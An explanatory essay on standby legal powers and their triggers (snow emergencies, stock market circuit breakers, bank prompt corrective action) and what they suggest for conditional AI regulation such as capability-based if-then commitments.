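# Standby legal powers in other fields as models for AI triggers

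## What a standby legal power is and how to judge one

A standby power is a legal power that lawmakers grant in advance and that someone may use only after a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Stock exchanges, for example, can stop trading when prices fall far enough, and bank supervisors, health authorities and wartime governments also have standby powers. Lawmakers have begun to write triggers for AI too. Some laws now in force attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and some bills would let a government shut a system down. These triggers are too new to have much of a record, unlike the older ones, whose long record covers crashes, epidemics and wars. People still disagree about what that record shows.

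Standby legal powers date back at least to 1792, when people in western Pennsylvania, Virginia and the Carolinas began forcibly resisting a federal tax on whiskey. Congress passed a law that let the president send the militia against an insurrection, but only after a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington issued the proclamation in August 1794, and when the resistance continued, he took command of the troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019), Congress kept passing laws like this one. In 1973 a Senate committee counted about 470 provisions giving the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency, the vast majority of them dormant until the president declared one.

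### The parts of a trigger

Snow parking bans illustrate the parts of a standby power. According to the City of Peoria's *Parking Restrictions*, a ban in Peoria, Illinois, takes effect automatically once two inches of snow have built up. The indicator, which is what the trigger measures, is the depth of snow. The threshold, the value at which the trigger is met, is two inches. The consequence is that every car must leave the city streets, and the city tickets and tows any that stay, with a fine of at least $250. Under the exit rule, the ban ends after 48 hours unless it is lifted sooner. No decider is needed at two inches, although officials may also declare a ban on other grounds.

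This is an automatic trigger. Somebody still has to measure the snow, but nobody has to conclude that the snow is bad enough.

Minneapolis, by contrast, uses a discretionary trigger, which takes effect only when a named official or body finds the condition met. The City of Minneapolis' *More about winter weather and snow emergencies* says there is no formula. The Director of Public Works decides after considering earlier snowfall, street conditions, the forecast and the time of year. Three and a half inches in January on top of existing snow may justify an emergency, while six inches in March with warm weather on the way may not. This discretion lets the director avoid clearing snow that is about to melt, but the director can also hesitate or give in to complaints about towing, which cannot happen under a two-inch rule.

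Guided discretion lies between the two. A published indicator gives a recommended action, and an official decides what to do and explains why. Ely, Iowa, comes close to this but lacks the duty to explain. The City of Ely's *Snow Emergency Procedures* normally define an emergency as two inches of snow, but any amount can count if it comes with ice, rain or wind. Banking has the full version, and "guided discretion" is an official term there. European authorities can require banks to build up extra capital while credit is growing fast. They must publish a benchmark for that extra capital every quarter, but they don't have to follow it. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) encourages them to use their own judgment, warns that the indicator may mislead, and recommends that they tell the public what information they used and how.

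This distinction overlaps with an older one that lawyers draw between rules and standards. "Two inches of snow" is a rule. Section 76 of Britain's Water Industry Act 1991, headed *Temporary bans on use*, contains a standard, under which a water company may forbid garden hoses and the like if it thinks it faces, or may face, "a serious shortage of water." The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while somebody else gives a standard its content afterward. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to use because everyone affected has to guess how an official or a court will read them. Rules also tend to cover cases they should not (the March snowfall) and miss cases they should cover (half an inch of ice).

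The distinction between automatic and discretionary triggers differs slightly from the distinction between rules and standards. An automatic trigger has to be a rule, since there is nobody to interpret a standard. A discretionary trigger can rest on a rule or a standard. For example, a city could tell its director to declare an emergency at three inches, in which case the director would only have to read the gauge.

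It seems to follow from Kaplow's point about costs that rules suit dangers that recur often, because a rule drafted once can be used many times and drafters can learn from earlier cases. But the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, defined emergencies as conditions too unstable or too rare to "admit of their being dealt with according to rule." If Corwin was right, writing a precise trigger for a danger that has never occurred is close to a contradiction. Much of the argument over AI triggers concerns this difficulty.

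### Misses and false alarms

A standby power can fail in two ways. In a miss, the danger is real but officials use the power too late or not at all. In a false alarm, officials use the power but the danger is absent or small. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better indicator.

How many false alarms are worth putting up with? Forecasters have a standard way of working this out. Suppose that a halt costs C and prevents a loss L, and that without the halt the loss would happen with probability p. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Halting costs C whatever happens. So halting pays when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

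p > C/L.

If a halt causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 50, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1/50, or 2%. Suppose the chance is 4% on each of fifty occasions. Halting every time causes a total loss of 50, while never halting leads to two disasters on average, for a loss of 100. Halting every time is therefore the better policy, but about 48 of the 50 halts will be false alarms, and an official would have a hard time defending that record even though the arithmetic supports it.

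Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, tried to quantify this difficulty, starting with the fable itself. Responding to a shout costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60, and protects three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his shouts could then be false, but the villagers in the story stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

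Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who obey a warning fall as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, where every forecast probability is equally frequent and protection is very cheap, the best warning threshold is a probability of about 58%, whereas the plain C/L rule would set it near zero. With a public more tolerant of false alarms and a C/L of 1%, the best threshold is around 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the expected cost by more than half.

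The model does not support always waiting until officials are fairly sure when the event is rare. If confident forecasts hardly ever occur and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. People then respond only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never come, so the warnings are worth less. People can ignore a weather warning, but a trading halt binds everyone on the exchange. With a binding power, false alarms probably do damage in a different way, by making officials reluctant to use the power again or leading legislators to take it away.

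The C/L rule also assumes that the halt works. If a halt prevents the loss only half the time, the break-even chance in the example doubles to 4%. The rule treats the choice as now or never, though an official can often wait for better information. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the model to cover waiting, and the answer then depends on how much the forecast is likely to improve and on what acting early is worth. The rule also ignores who bears C and L. A company ordered to stop selling a product bears most of C, while strangers may bear most of L, so two honest people can do the same calculation and get different answers. For AI, there is no agreed figure for L or p.

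### Why conditional rules appeal to people who disagree about AI

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years and people who expect it much later, or never, have trouble agreeing on what the law should require today, but both can accept a conditional rule. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed policies with automatic triggers tied to capability milestones, so that strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. Until regulation was ready, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if their models turned out to have specific dangerous capabilities.

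Holden Karnofsky explained the general idea in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had worked on an earlier version with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies along these lines. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person with no relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He suggests in a note that this might mean a chance above 10% for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer with such a model may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it, and must store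 it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

This commitment has the same parts as the parking ban, but its trigger is harder to measure. The most direct test would be an experiment in which novices try to build a weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers instead use easier tests, such as biology questions, and leave a margin by acting when a model seems to be getting close to the dangerous capability. Somebody has to judge what "close" means, so the commitment is more like Minneapolis's rule than Peoria's. The exit rule is also unusual, because the delay ends when the safeguards are ready, even though the dangerous capability remains.

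As Karnofsky describes the bargain, people who think the capability is imminent can expect real safeguards soon, and people who think it is remote can expect little burden beyond testing. An essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the approach "worldview-agnostic" for the same reason. The label fits disagreements about timing, but the two camps may also disagree about C and L, and then they will want different thresholds. Karnofsky concedes part of this, noting that no test can completely rule out a capability, so someone who thinks the risk is both huge and near will probably never find such a commitment cautious enough.

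A more practical objection, raised even by some supporters of the idea, is that it is too early to write particular conditions into law. Karnofsky thought it "likely too early to prescribe adherence to specific if-then commitments" and hoped that companies would try them out first. The Transformer essay agreed, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or what to do about them. But it also warned that if legislation takes 24 months and work starts only when a model crosses the threshold, the law may come too late. It proposed requiring companies to write commitments and keep them, without dictating the contents. California and the European Union have since taken roughly this approach.

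Later events partly support the objection. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that no one has yet published a single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk, although governments and companies set this goal at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Meanwhile, the conditions are no longer hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

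Anthropic, which had adopted a policy of this kind in 2023, was among the companies that had to act without clear evidence of how high the risk was. It switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish, which makes waiting for a better forecast much less attractive.

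Still, according to the same review, the policy pushed the company to build better safeguards than it otherwise would have, so the trigger had some use despite its uncertainty. The objection also applies mainly to the indicator and the threshold. Lawmakers can settle who decides, what that person may order and when the order lapses before the science of testing matures.

### Five questions for any standby power

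A power can look excellent on paper and fail at any of several points, so it helps to ask about them separately.

1. Did the indicator move in time? What matters is the lead time, the interval between the trigger being met and the harm it should prevent. Minneapolis usually declares a snow emergency before 6 p.m. and starts towing at 9 p.m., which gives drivers about three hours. An indicator that moves only once the damage is under way is a record of the event and not much use as a warning.

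2. Did anyone act on it? With a discretionary trigger, this is where many misses are likely to occur. Even an automatic one needs people to carry it out. Minneapolis tows about 1,100 cars in an average snow emergency, which the City of Minneapolis puts at only about a fifth of those parked illegally.

3. Did the action help? This is often the hardest to answer, because a danger that officials prevented and a danger that never existed can look the same afterward. Even where there is something to measure, a lot depends on the measure. The Environment Agency's *Why do we have temporary use (hosepipe) bans during a drought?* (2025) cites research on past droughts in which bans cut the water that companies put into their networks by 3 to 5%. Yorkshire Water reported a 10% fall in 2025, but that was in domestic use alone.

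4. Did people change their behavior to avoid or exploit the threshold? *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds invite this, and cites the experience of bank regulators. An AI developer might, for instance, train a model with slightly less computation than the law's cut-off. An indicator that worked well before anyone attached consequences to it may stop working once they do.

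5. Did the power end when the danger did? An expiry date is only a guess, made in advance, about how long the danger will last, and a power with no expiry date depends on somebody remembering to end it. President Woodrow Wilson declared a national emergency over shipping in February 1917. The war ended in November 1918, and the emergency stayed in force until Congress terminated it in March 1921.

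## Stock market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when stock prices fall too far in a single day. In the United States, the exchanges write the rule and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves it. A computer triggers the circuit breaker automatically by comparing an index with a threshold, so nobody has to decide whether the fall is a panic or a sensible response to bad news. The rule dates from 1988 and has since produced a false alarm and a miss, and the exchanges changed the thresholds after each.

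### How the American rule works

The indicator is the fall in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, from the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, gives thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. If the index closes at 5,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

| Fall from previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
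|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so an index hovering around 7% down cannot stop the market repeatedly. The exception after 3:25 p.m. lets trading finish normally at 4 p.m. Many financial contracts settle at closing prices, and a firm that cannot trade just before the close may be stuck with a loss.

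*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, describes how the breaker works. From 9:30 a.m. a computer checks the index every second. When the index is down 7%, the computer sends out a message, and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, as well as in options. After 15 minutes, each stock's home exchange holds an auction to find a new price, so ending the halt, like starting it, requires no decision.

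People still carry out part of this process. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the index trade, does not receive the automatic message. In March 2020 its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and halted trading manually about a minute late, by which time about 4,400 contracts had traded. The exchanges rehearse the procedure four times a year.

### A threshold that went out of date

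On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell almost 23%. By the middle of the next day, the market was close to shutting down without anyone ordering it to. Sell orders piled up, trading stopped in one stock after another, several options and futures exchanges suspended business without coordinating, and rumors spread that clearinghouses had failed. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) recounts that a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued in its January 1988 report that a bad enough crash will stop trading anyway, so planned halts are better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the task force also recognized that trading in stocks and futures would have to stop at the same time.

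That October, the exchanges adopted rules to halt trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls were 12% and 19% of the index at the time. But the thresholds stayed in points while stock prices more than tripled over the next nine years, so the same point drop became a much smaller percentage fall.

| Date | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
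| October 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%) | 400 points (7%) |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) |
| October 27, 1997 | 350 points (4.54%) | 550 points (7.1%) |

The federal working group that followed up the Brady report knew the thresholds would need updating and expected a review every quarter to keep them near 12% and 20%. The SEC urged the exchanges to raise them in July 1996 and again that October. By then a 250-point fall was only 4.1% of the Dow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, still less than half the original percentages. By October 1997, a first threshold of 12% would have been about 925 points.

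On October 27, 1997, amid worries about Asian economies, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day at 3:30 p.m. The next day the Dow rose 4.7%.

The SEC staff who studied the episode found that the Dow had fallen by as much as 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. Every firm they interviewed thought trading should have continued, and most had their traders wait out the halt. The halt was a false alarm, and the early close did some harm, since one firm lost over $1 million on an options position it could not close out. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Richard Grasso, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, conceded that week that the triggers might have been too tight. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to triggers at falls of 10%, 20% and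 30%, and recalculated the point values every quarter.

### The flash crash and halts for single stocks

The new thresholds proved too wide. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. The drop never reached the 10% threshold, which in any case could not trigger a halt after 2:30 p.m. About one stock or fund in seven fell further than the market as a whole, and some traded at a penny. An automatic five-second pause in S&P 500 futures did take effect at about 2:45. The fall ended at around the same time, though one event cannot prove that the pause ended it.

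In 2012 the SEC approved the current market-wide rule, with lower thresholds, shorter halts and a later cut-off. The working group said the industry had in effect chosen thresholds between those that were too low in 1997 and those that were too high in 2010.

But a market-wide index can look fairly healthy while individual stocks collapse, so the exchanges also needed halts for single stocks. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* traces these to a trial that began in June 2010. At first, a stock that moved 10% in five minutes stopped trading for five minutes. The replacement, called limit up-limit down, sets a moving band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band prevents mistaken trades that would have triggered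 a halt under the older rule only after they had gone through.

The system malfunctioned on Monday, August 24, 2015. Prices fell steeply at the open, many stocks started trading late, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other securities. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they could not work out that value while many of the holdings were not trading, so some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

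The design of the bands made this worse. When a stock or fund opened without a trade, the exchanges centered its band on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. In a disorderly market that midpoint could be far from any sensible price, and the band blocked the price from recovering. Many of the pauses stopped prices from rising. The exchanges later switched to using the previous day's closing price when there was no opening trade.

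The market-wide indicator also understated the fall that morning, because the S&P 500 still used Friday's prices for stocks that had not opened on their home exchange. Even a simple indicator can therefore fail in the conditions it is meant to detect. The index's publisher later began using prices from all exchanges, a change that the working group thought had probably made the index more accurate in March 2020.

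*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that suspending trading in a single stock may not improve trading in that stock but does help keep trouble from spreading to others when the market is falling.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide rule first halted trading in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and halted it three more times within ten days. All four halts came at the 7% threshold.

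| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The rule is meant to keep trading orderly, and the SEC said in 1988 that it was not meant to stop prices from reaching new levels. Prices fell further after every halt, but by that standard the halts worked well mechanically. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three mornings with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal opening in January, so buyers were still in the market.

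It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed the market. The working group found that second-to-second movements in quoted prices were unusually large early on the halt days, but soon after trading resumed they fell to roughly the level of other days that spring. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. But the first minutes of a trading day are often the most volatile, and three of the four halts began within six minutes of the open, so prices might have settled by mid-morning even without the halts.

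*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to deal with this by comparing changes in trading around the halts with changes in a comparison group. It found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening, and that the gap between buying and selling prices, a cost of trading, widened. But trading volume also rose, and the stocks that had fallen hardest attracted buyers. On balance, the study still favored the halts.

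The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, published a more favorable study in May 2022. According to its abstract, carried by John Lothian News, returns stabilized after the halts, trading became cheaper and prices became more informative. The two studies seem to disagree about trading costs, though one describes the moments just after reopening and the other an average. The trade body also has an obvious interest in the result.

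Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, March 2020 produced four more false alarms. But they stopped trading for only an hour in total, so it is reasonable to tolerate quite a lot of them.

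### China's four-day rule

False alarms were far more expensive in China. After the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015, the securities regulator designed a circuit breaker that took effect on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in either direction from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. on January 4, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but by 1:33 the index was down 7% and trading ended for the day. On January 7, the index was down 5% by 9:42 a.m. The market reopened at 9:57 and closed for the day at 9:58, after about 13 minutes of trading.

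On January 5 the regulator was still defending the rule, saying that the market needed time to adapt, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*. Two days later it suspended the rule. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect," according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

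Analysts blamed the thresholds, which were low and only two percentage points apart. After a 5% halt, traders knew that a little more selling would stop them from trading until the next day. The American thresholds of October 1997 were also too low and too close together, and the SEC staff had pointed out the danger of closing the market early 17 years before the Chinese halts. Academic studies have mostly not supported the Chinese rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

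### The magnet effect

The Chinese episode is the best-known example of a suspected magnet effect, an idea the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out in 1994. In a magnet effect, as the market nears the threshold for a halt, traders who would otherwise have spread their sales over time sell early to get out before trading stops, which makes the halt more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of why this might happen even if nobody panics. Investors who have borrowed money to buy shares can sell a few whenever bad news arrives while the market is open. During a halt they cannot sell, and a large enough fall in value could wipe them out before trading resumes. They therefore want to hold fewer shares by the time a halt begins, and the price has to drop until more cautious investors are willing to buy them. Because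 everyone can see the threshold coming, the selling starts early. In the model, volatility rises sharply as the threshold gets closer, and the chance of hitting it grows faster and faster.

In the model, a trading halt leaves investors worse off when they trade mainly to share risk, because it stops them from doing so. It can leave them better off when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

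To test the model, Chen and his coauthors used S&P 500 futures transactions from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. According to Vereckey's summary, volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all increased as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. But a fall of almost 7% usually follows terrible news, which would make the market turbulent even without a circuit breaker.

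Jian and colleagues had a better comparison, because China had a circuit breaker for only four days. In second-by-second futures prices, they found that sudden jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold. Distance from the same levels made no difference in a comparison period without the rule, which included a fall big enough to have stopped trading. But even with the rule in force, neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further price fall rose near the threshold. The study therefore supports a narrower magnet effect in China than the popular story suggests, and its evidence comes from only two days of halts.

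Other evidence points against a magnet effect. In 1997 the Dow came within seven points of its first threshold at 1:59 p.m., then recovered about 70 points before falling again. The trade body's study of March 2020 found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee had proposed, partly because of China, raising the first threshold back to 10%. The working group responded that it saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, noting that the index had fallen about 6% on March 11 and more than 12% on March 16 without reaching the next threshold. But on March 16 the index crossed 7% in one second, leaving no time to react to the threshold, and the other two early halts are not much more informative.

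Some of the disagreement may come from treating different kinds of halt as one. Firms that the SEC interviewed in 1997 said that the second threshold, which would end the trading day, strongly pulled prices toward it. Prices fell about three times as fast on the way to it as on the way to the first, though the SEC staff would not draw a firm conclusion from a single event. China's 7% threshold also closed the market for the day. A 15-minute pause gives traders much less reason to rush. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that prices slowed as they approached China's daily limits on individual stocks, which allow trading to continue at the limit price. If this reading is correct, the American threshold most likely to pull prices toward it is 20%, which the market has not approached under the present rule and about which the working group declined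 to draw a conclusion.

Chen advises setting thresholds relative to a market's normal volatility. By that standard, China's 5% threshold was badly chosen, because it was tighter than America's even though China's market was more volatile. South Korea may now have a similar problem. Its rule stops trading for 20 minutes after falls of 8% and 15% and closes the market after a fall of 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Trading had stopped at least eight times that year by July 29, 2026, when The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported a second halt in two days. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes more halts on October 15. A percentage threshold does not tighten as the index rises, as the Dow thresholds did, but it can still become too tight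 when prices become more volatile.

Chen would also like regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. That would probably avoid some false alarms, but somebody would have to interpret the signs during a crash, and traders would have to guess what that person would decide. The working group preferred to keep a rule that everyone understands. Winkelmann (2025) identifies a drawback of that choice, finding that halts in S&P 500 futures delay the move to a new price and that prices then tend to overshoot.

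### What would carry over to AI

Exchanges can let a computer decide when to halt trading because the index is public, updates every second and is almost never disputed, and because a mistaken halt ends after 15 minutes. No measure of an AI model's danger is nearly as good, and a long delay to a model costs its developer much more. Pausing a model also does little if someone has already copied it. The lessons about keeping thresholds up to date apply better to AI. A fixed compute threshold can become outdated as the Dow thresholds did, and the 1988 plan for quarterly reviews suggests writing the adjustment into the rule itself. Developers can also anticipate a threshold, and some might rush to train or release a model before it applies.

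## Bank capital triggers

Bank capital is the money a bank's owners have put into it, plus the profits they have left in it, not money it has borrowed from depositors and others. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose anything.

Two standby powers use bank capital in different ways. In the United States, a low capital ratio obliges regulators to act against an individual bank, but this trigger tends to come late. Under Basel III, a set of international standards for bank regulation, fast credit growth across a country is a reason to make all its banks hold more capital. This trigger was supposed to come early, but national authorities can decline to use it, and most did not use it for years.

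### Prompt corrective action

Congress created the American rule, called prompt corrective action, in 1991. Regulators had been slow to deal with failing institutions during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and Congress wanted to make such delays harder. The law requires regulators to place every insured bank in one of five capital categories and to take harsher steps as its capital falls.

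The table shows two of the main ratios, with thresholds as of June 2026 from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The common equity ratio compares the strictest kind of capital with assets weighted by risk, so an ordinary business loan counts in full and a US Treasury bond counts as zero. The leverage ratio counts every asset in full, whatever its risk. A bank that misses either threshold drops into the lower category.

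| Category | Common equity ratio | Leverage ratio | Mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Same limit on dividends |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Bank submits a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and cannot grow until the regulator accepts it |
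| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator takes at least one stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or a merger; executive bonuses need approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | Regulator closes the bank within 90 days, with exceptions |

A regulator can choose an alternative to taking over the bank only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees and the regulator explains in writing why the alternative is better. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the two agencies renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver to take it over. Even then, the bank can stay open if it meets a list of conditions and the heads of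 both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

Prompt corrective action is partly automatic, because its limits on dividends and growth apply without anyone ordering them. The tougher steps require a decision by an official, who must choose at least one from a list. Regulators can also treat a bank as one capital category lower if they find it unsafe for reasons other than capital, but they cannot use this power to classify it as critically undercapitalized.

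### The test after 2008

There was little need for the rule at first. Four banks failed in 2004, and none between June 2004 and January 2007. After the financial crisis, Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, how well the rule had worked.

According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule.

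All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The median for the 25 banks that bypassed the rule was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower at banks that went through the process, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This comparison cannot show what would have happened without the law. Banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and the 25 banks that bypassed the rule may have benefited from that extra capital too. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90-day deadline also gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. *Fixing prompt corrective action* notes that average loss rates were higher than before 1991, but the collapse in property prices could explain this.

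Still, the Federal Reserve accepted that the rule had missed its main goal. Its director of banking supervision wrote in a letter, quoted in American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, that the rule "is not effective in preventing cost" to the insurance fund, though he valued it as a consistent way to close failed banks on time.

The main weakness was the indicator, capital, which falls only when a bank records a loss. That can be months after a borrower stops paying. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, which left little time for a rescue plan.

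Other indicators moved sooner. In GAO's model, an increase of one standard deviation in a bank's bad loans raised its chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. Based on several indicators combined, banks that later failed without triggering the rule had an average chance of failure of about 20% in early 2008, compared with 3% for healthy banks. A regulator who acted whenever the chance was 20% would be wrong about four times in five. The cost-loss rule might justify that, but the healthy banks affected would object.

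In April 1991, months before Congress passed the law, GAO's *Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed* recommended "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe practices. GAO had already found that capital typically lagged behind a bank's other problems. It had also found that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases it sampled. In February 2007, just before the crisis, GAO reported that regulators were generally following the new rule but that capital still lagged.

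Better indicators would not have been enough without a duty to act on them. Regulators had put more than 80% of the failed banks on a watch list, on average over a year before they failed. In many cases, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only days before the bank failed or triggered the capital rule.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, looked safe under this rule. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), its parent company had a common equity ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for similar banks and nearly twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalized. SVB failed on March 10, 2023.

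The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how this happened. SVB's assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion in four years. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and in 2022 rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5%. Accounting rules let banks value bonds at roughly their purchase price if they intend to hold them to maturity, so these losses did not reduce SVB's capital ratio.

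On March 8, SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise more capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. The next day they asked for $42 billion, almost three times the bank's capital. On March 10 the bank faced another $100 billion of requests that it could not meet, and California closed it. The FDIC later estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

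Even if SVB's capital ratio had collapsed on March 9, the law would generally have given the bank 45 days to write a plan. Congress designed the deadlines for banks that weaken over months.

SVB's supervisors had raised concerns about its risk management and access to cash since 2018. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved safety warnings, triple the average for its peers, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). GAO found that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began working on an enforcement action in the summer of 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. Both kinds of trigger failed because the capital ratio measured the wrong danger and officials who could have acted on better information took too long.

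GAO again asked Congress to add triggers based on other indicators, such as interest rate risk, and still lists the recommendation as open. FDIC officials saw benefits in the idea but warned that the indicators relevant to past crises might not be relevant to the next one. SVB's failure is good evidence for that warning. In GAO's 2011 model, large holdings of bonds and other securities made a bank look safer because it could sell them quickly, but SVB's very large holdings helped cause its failure.

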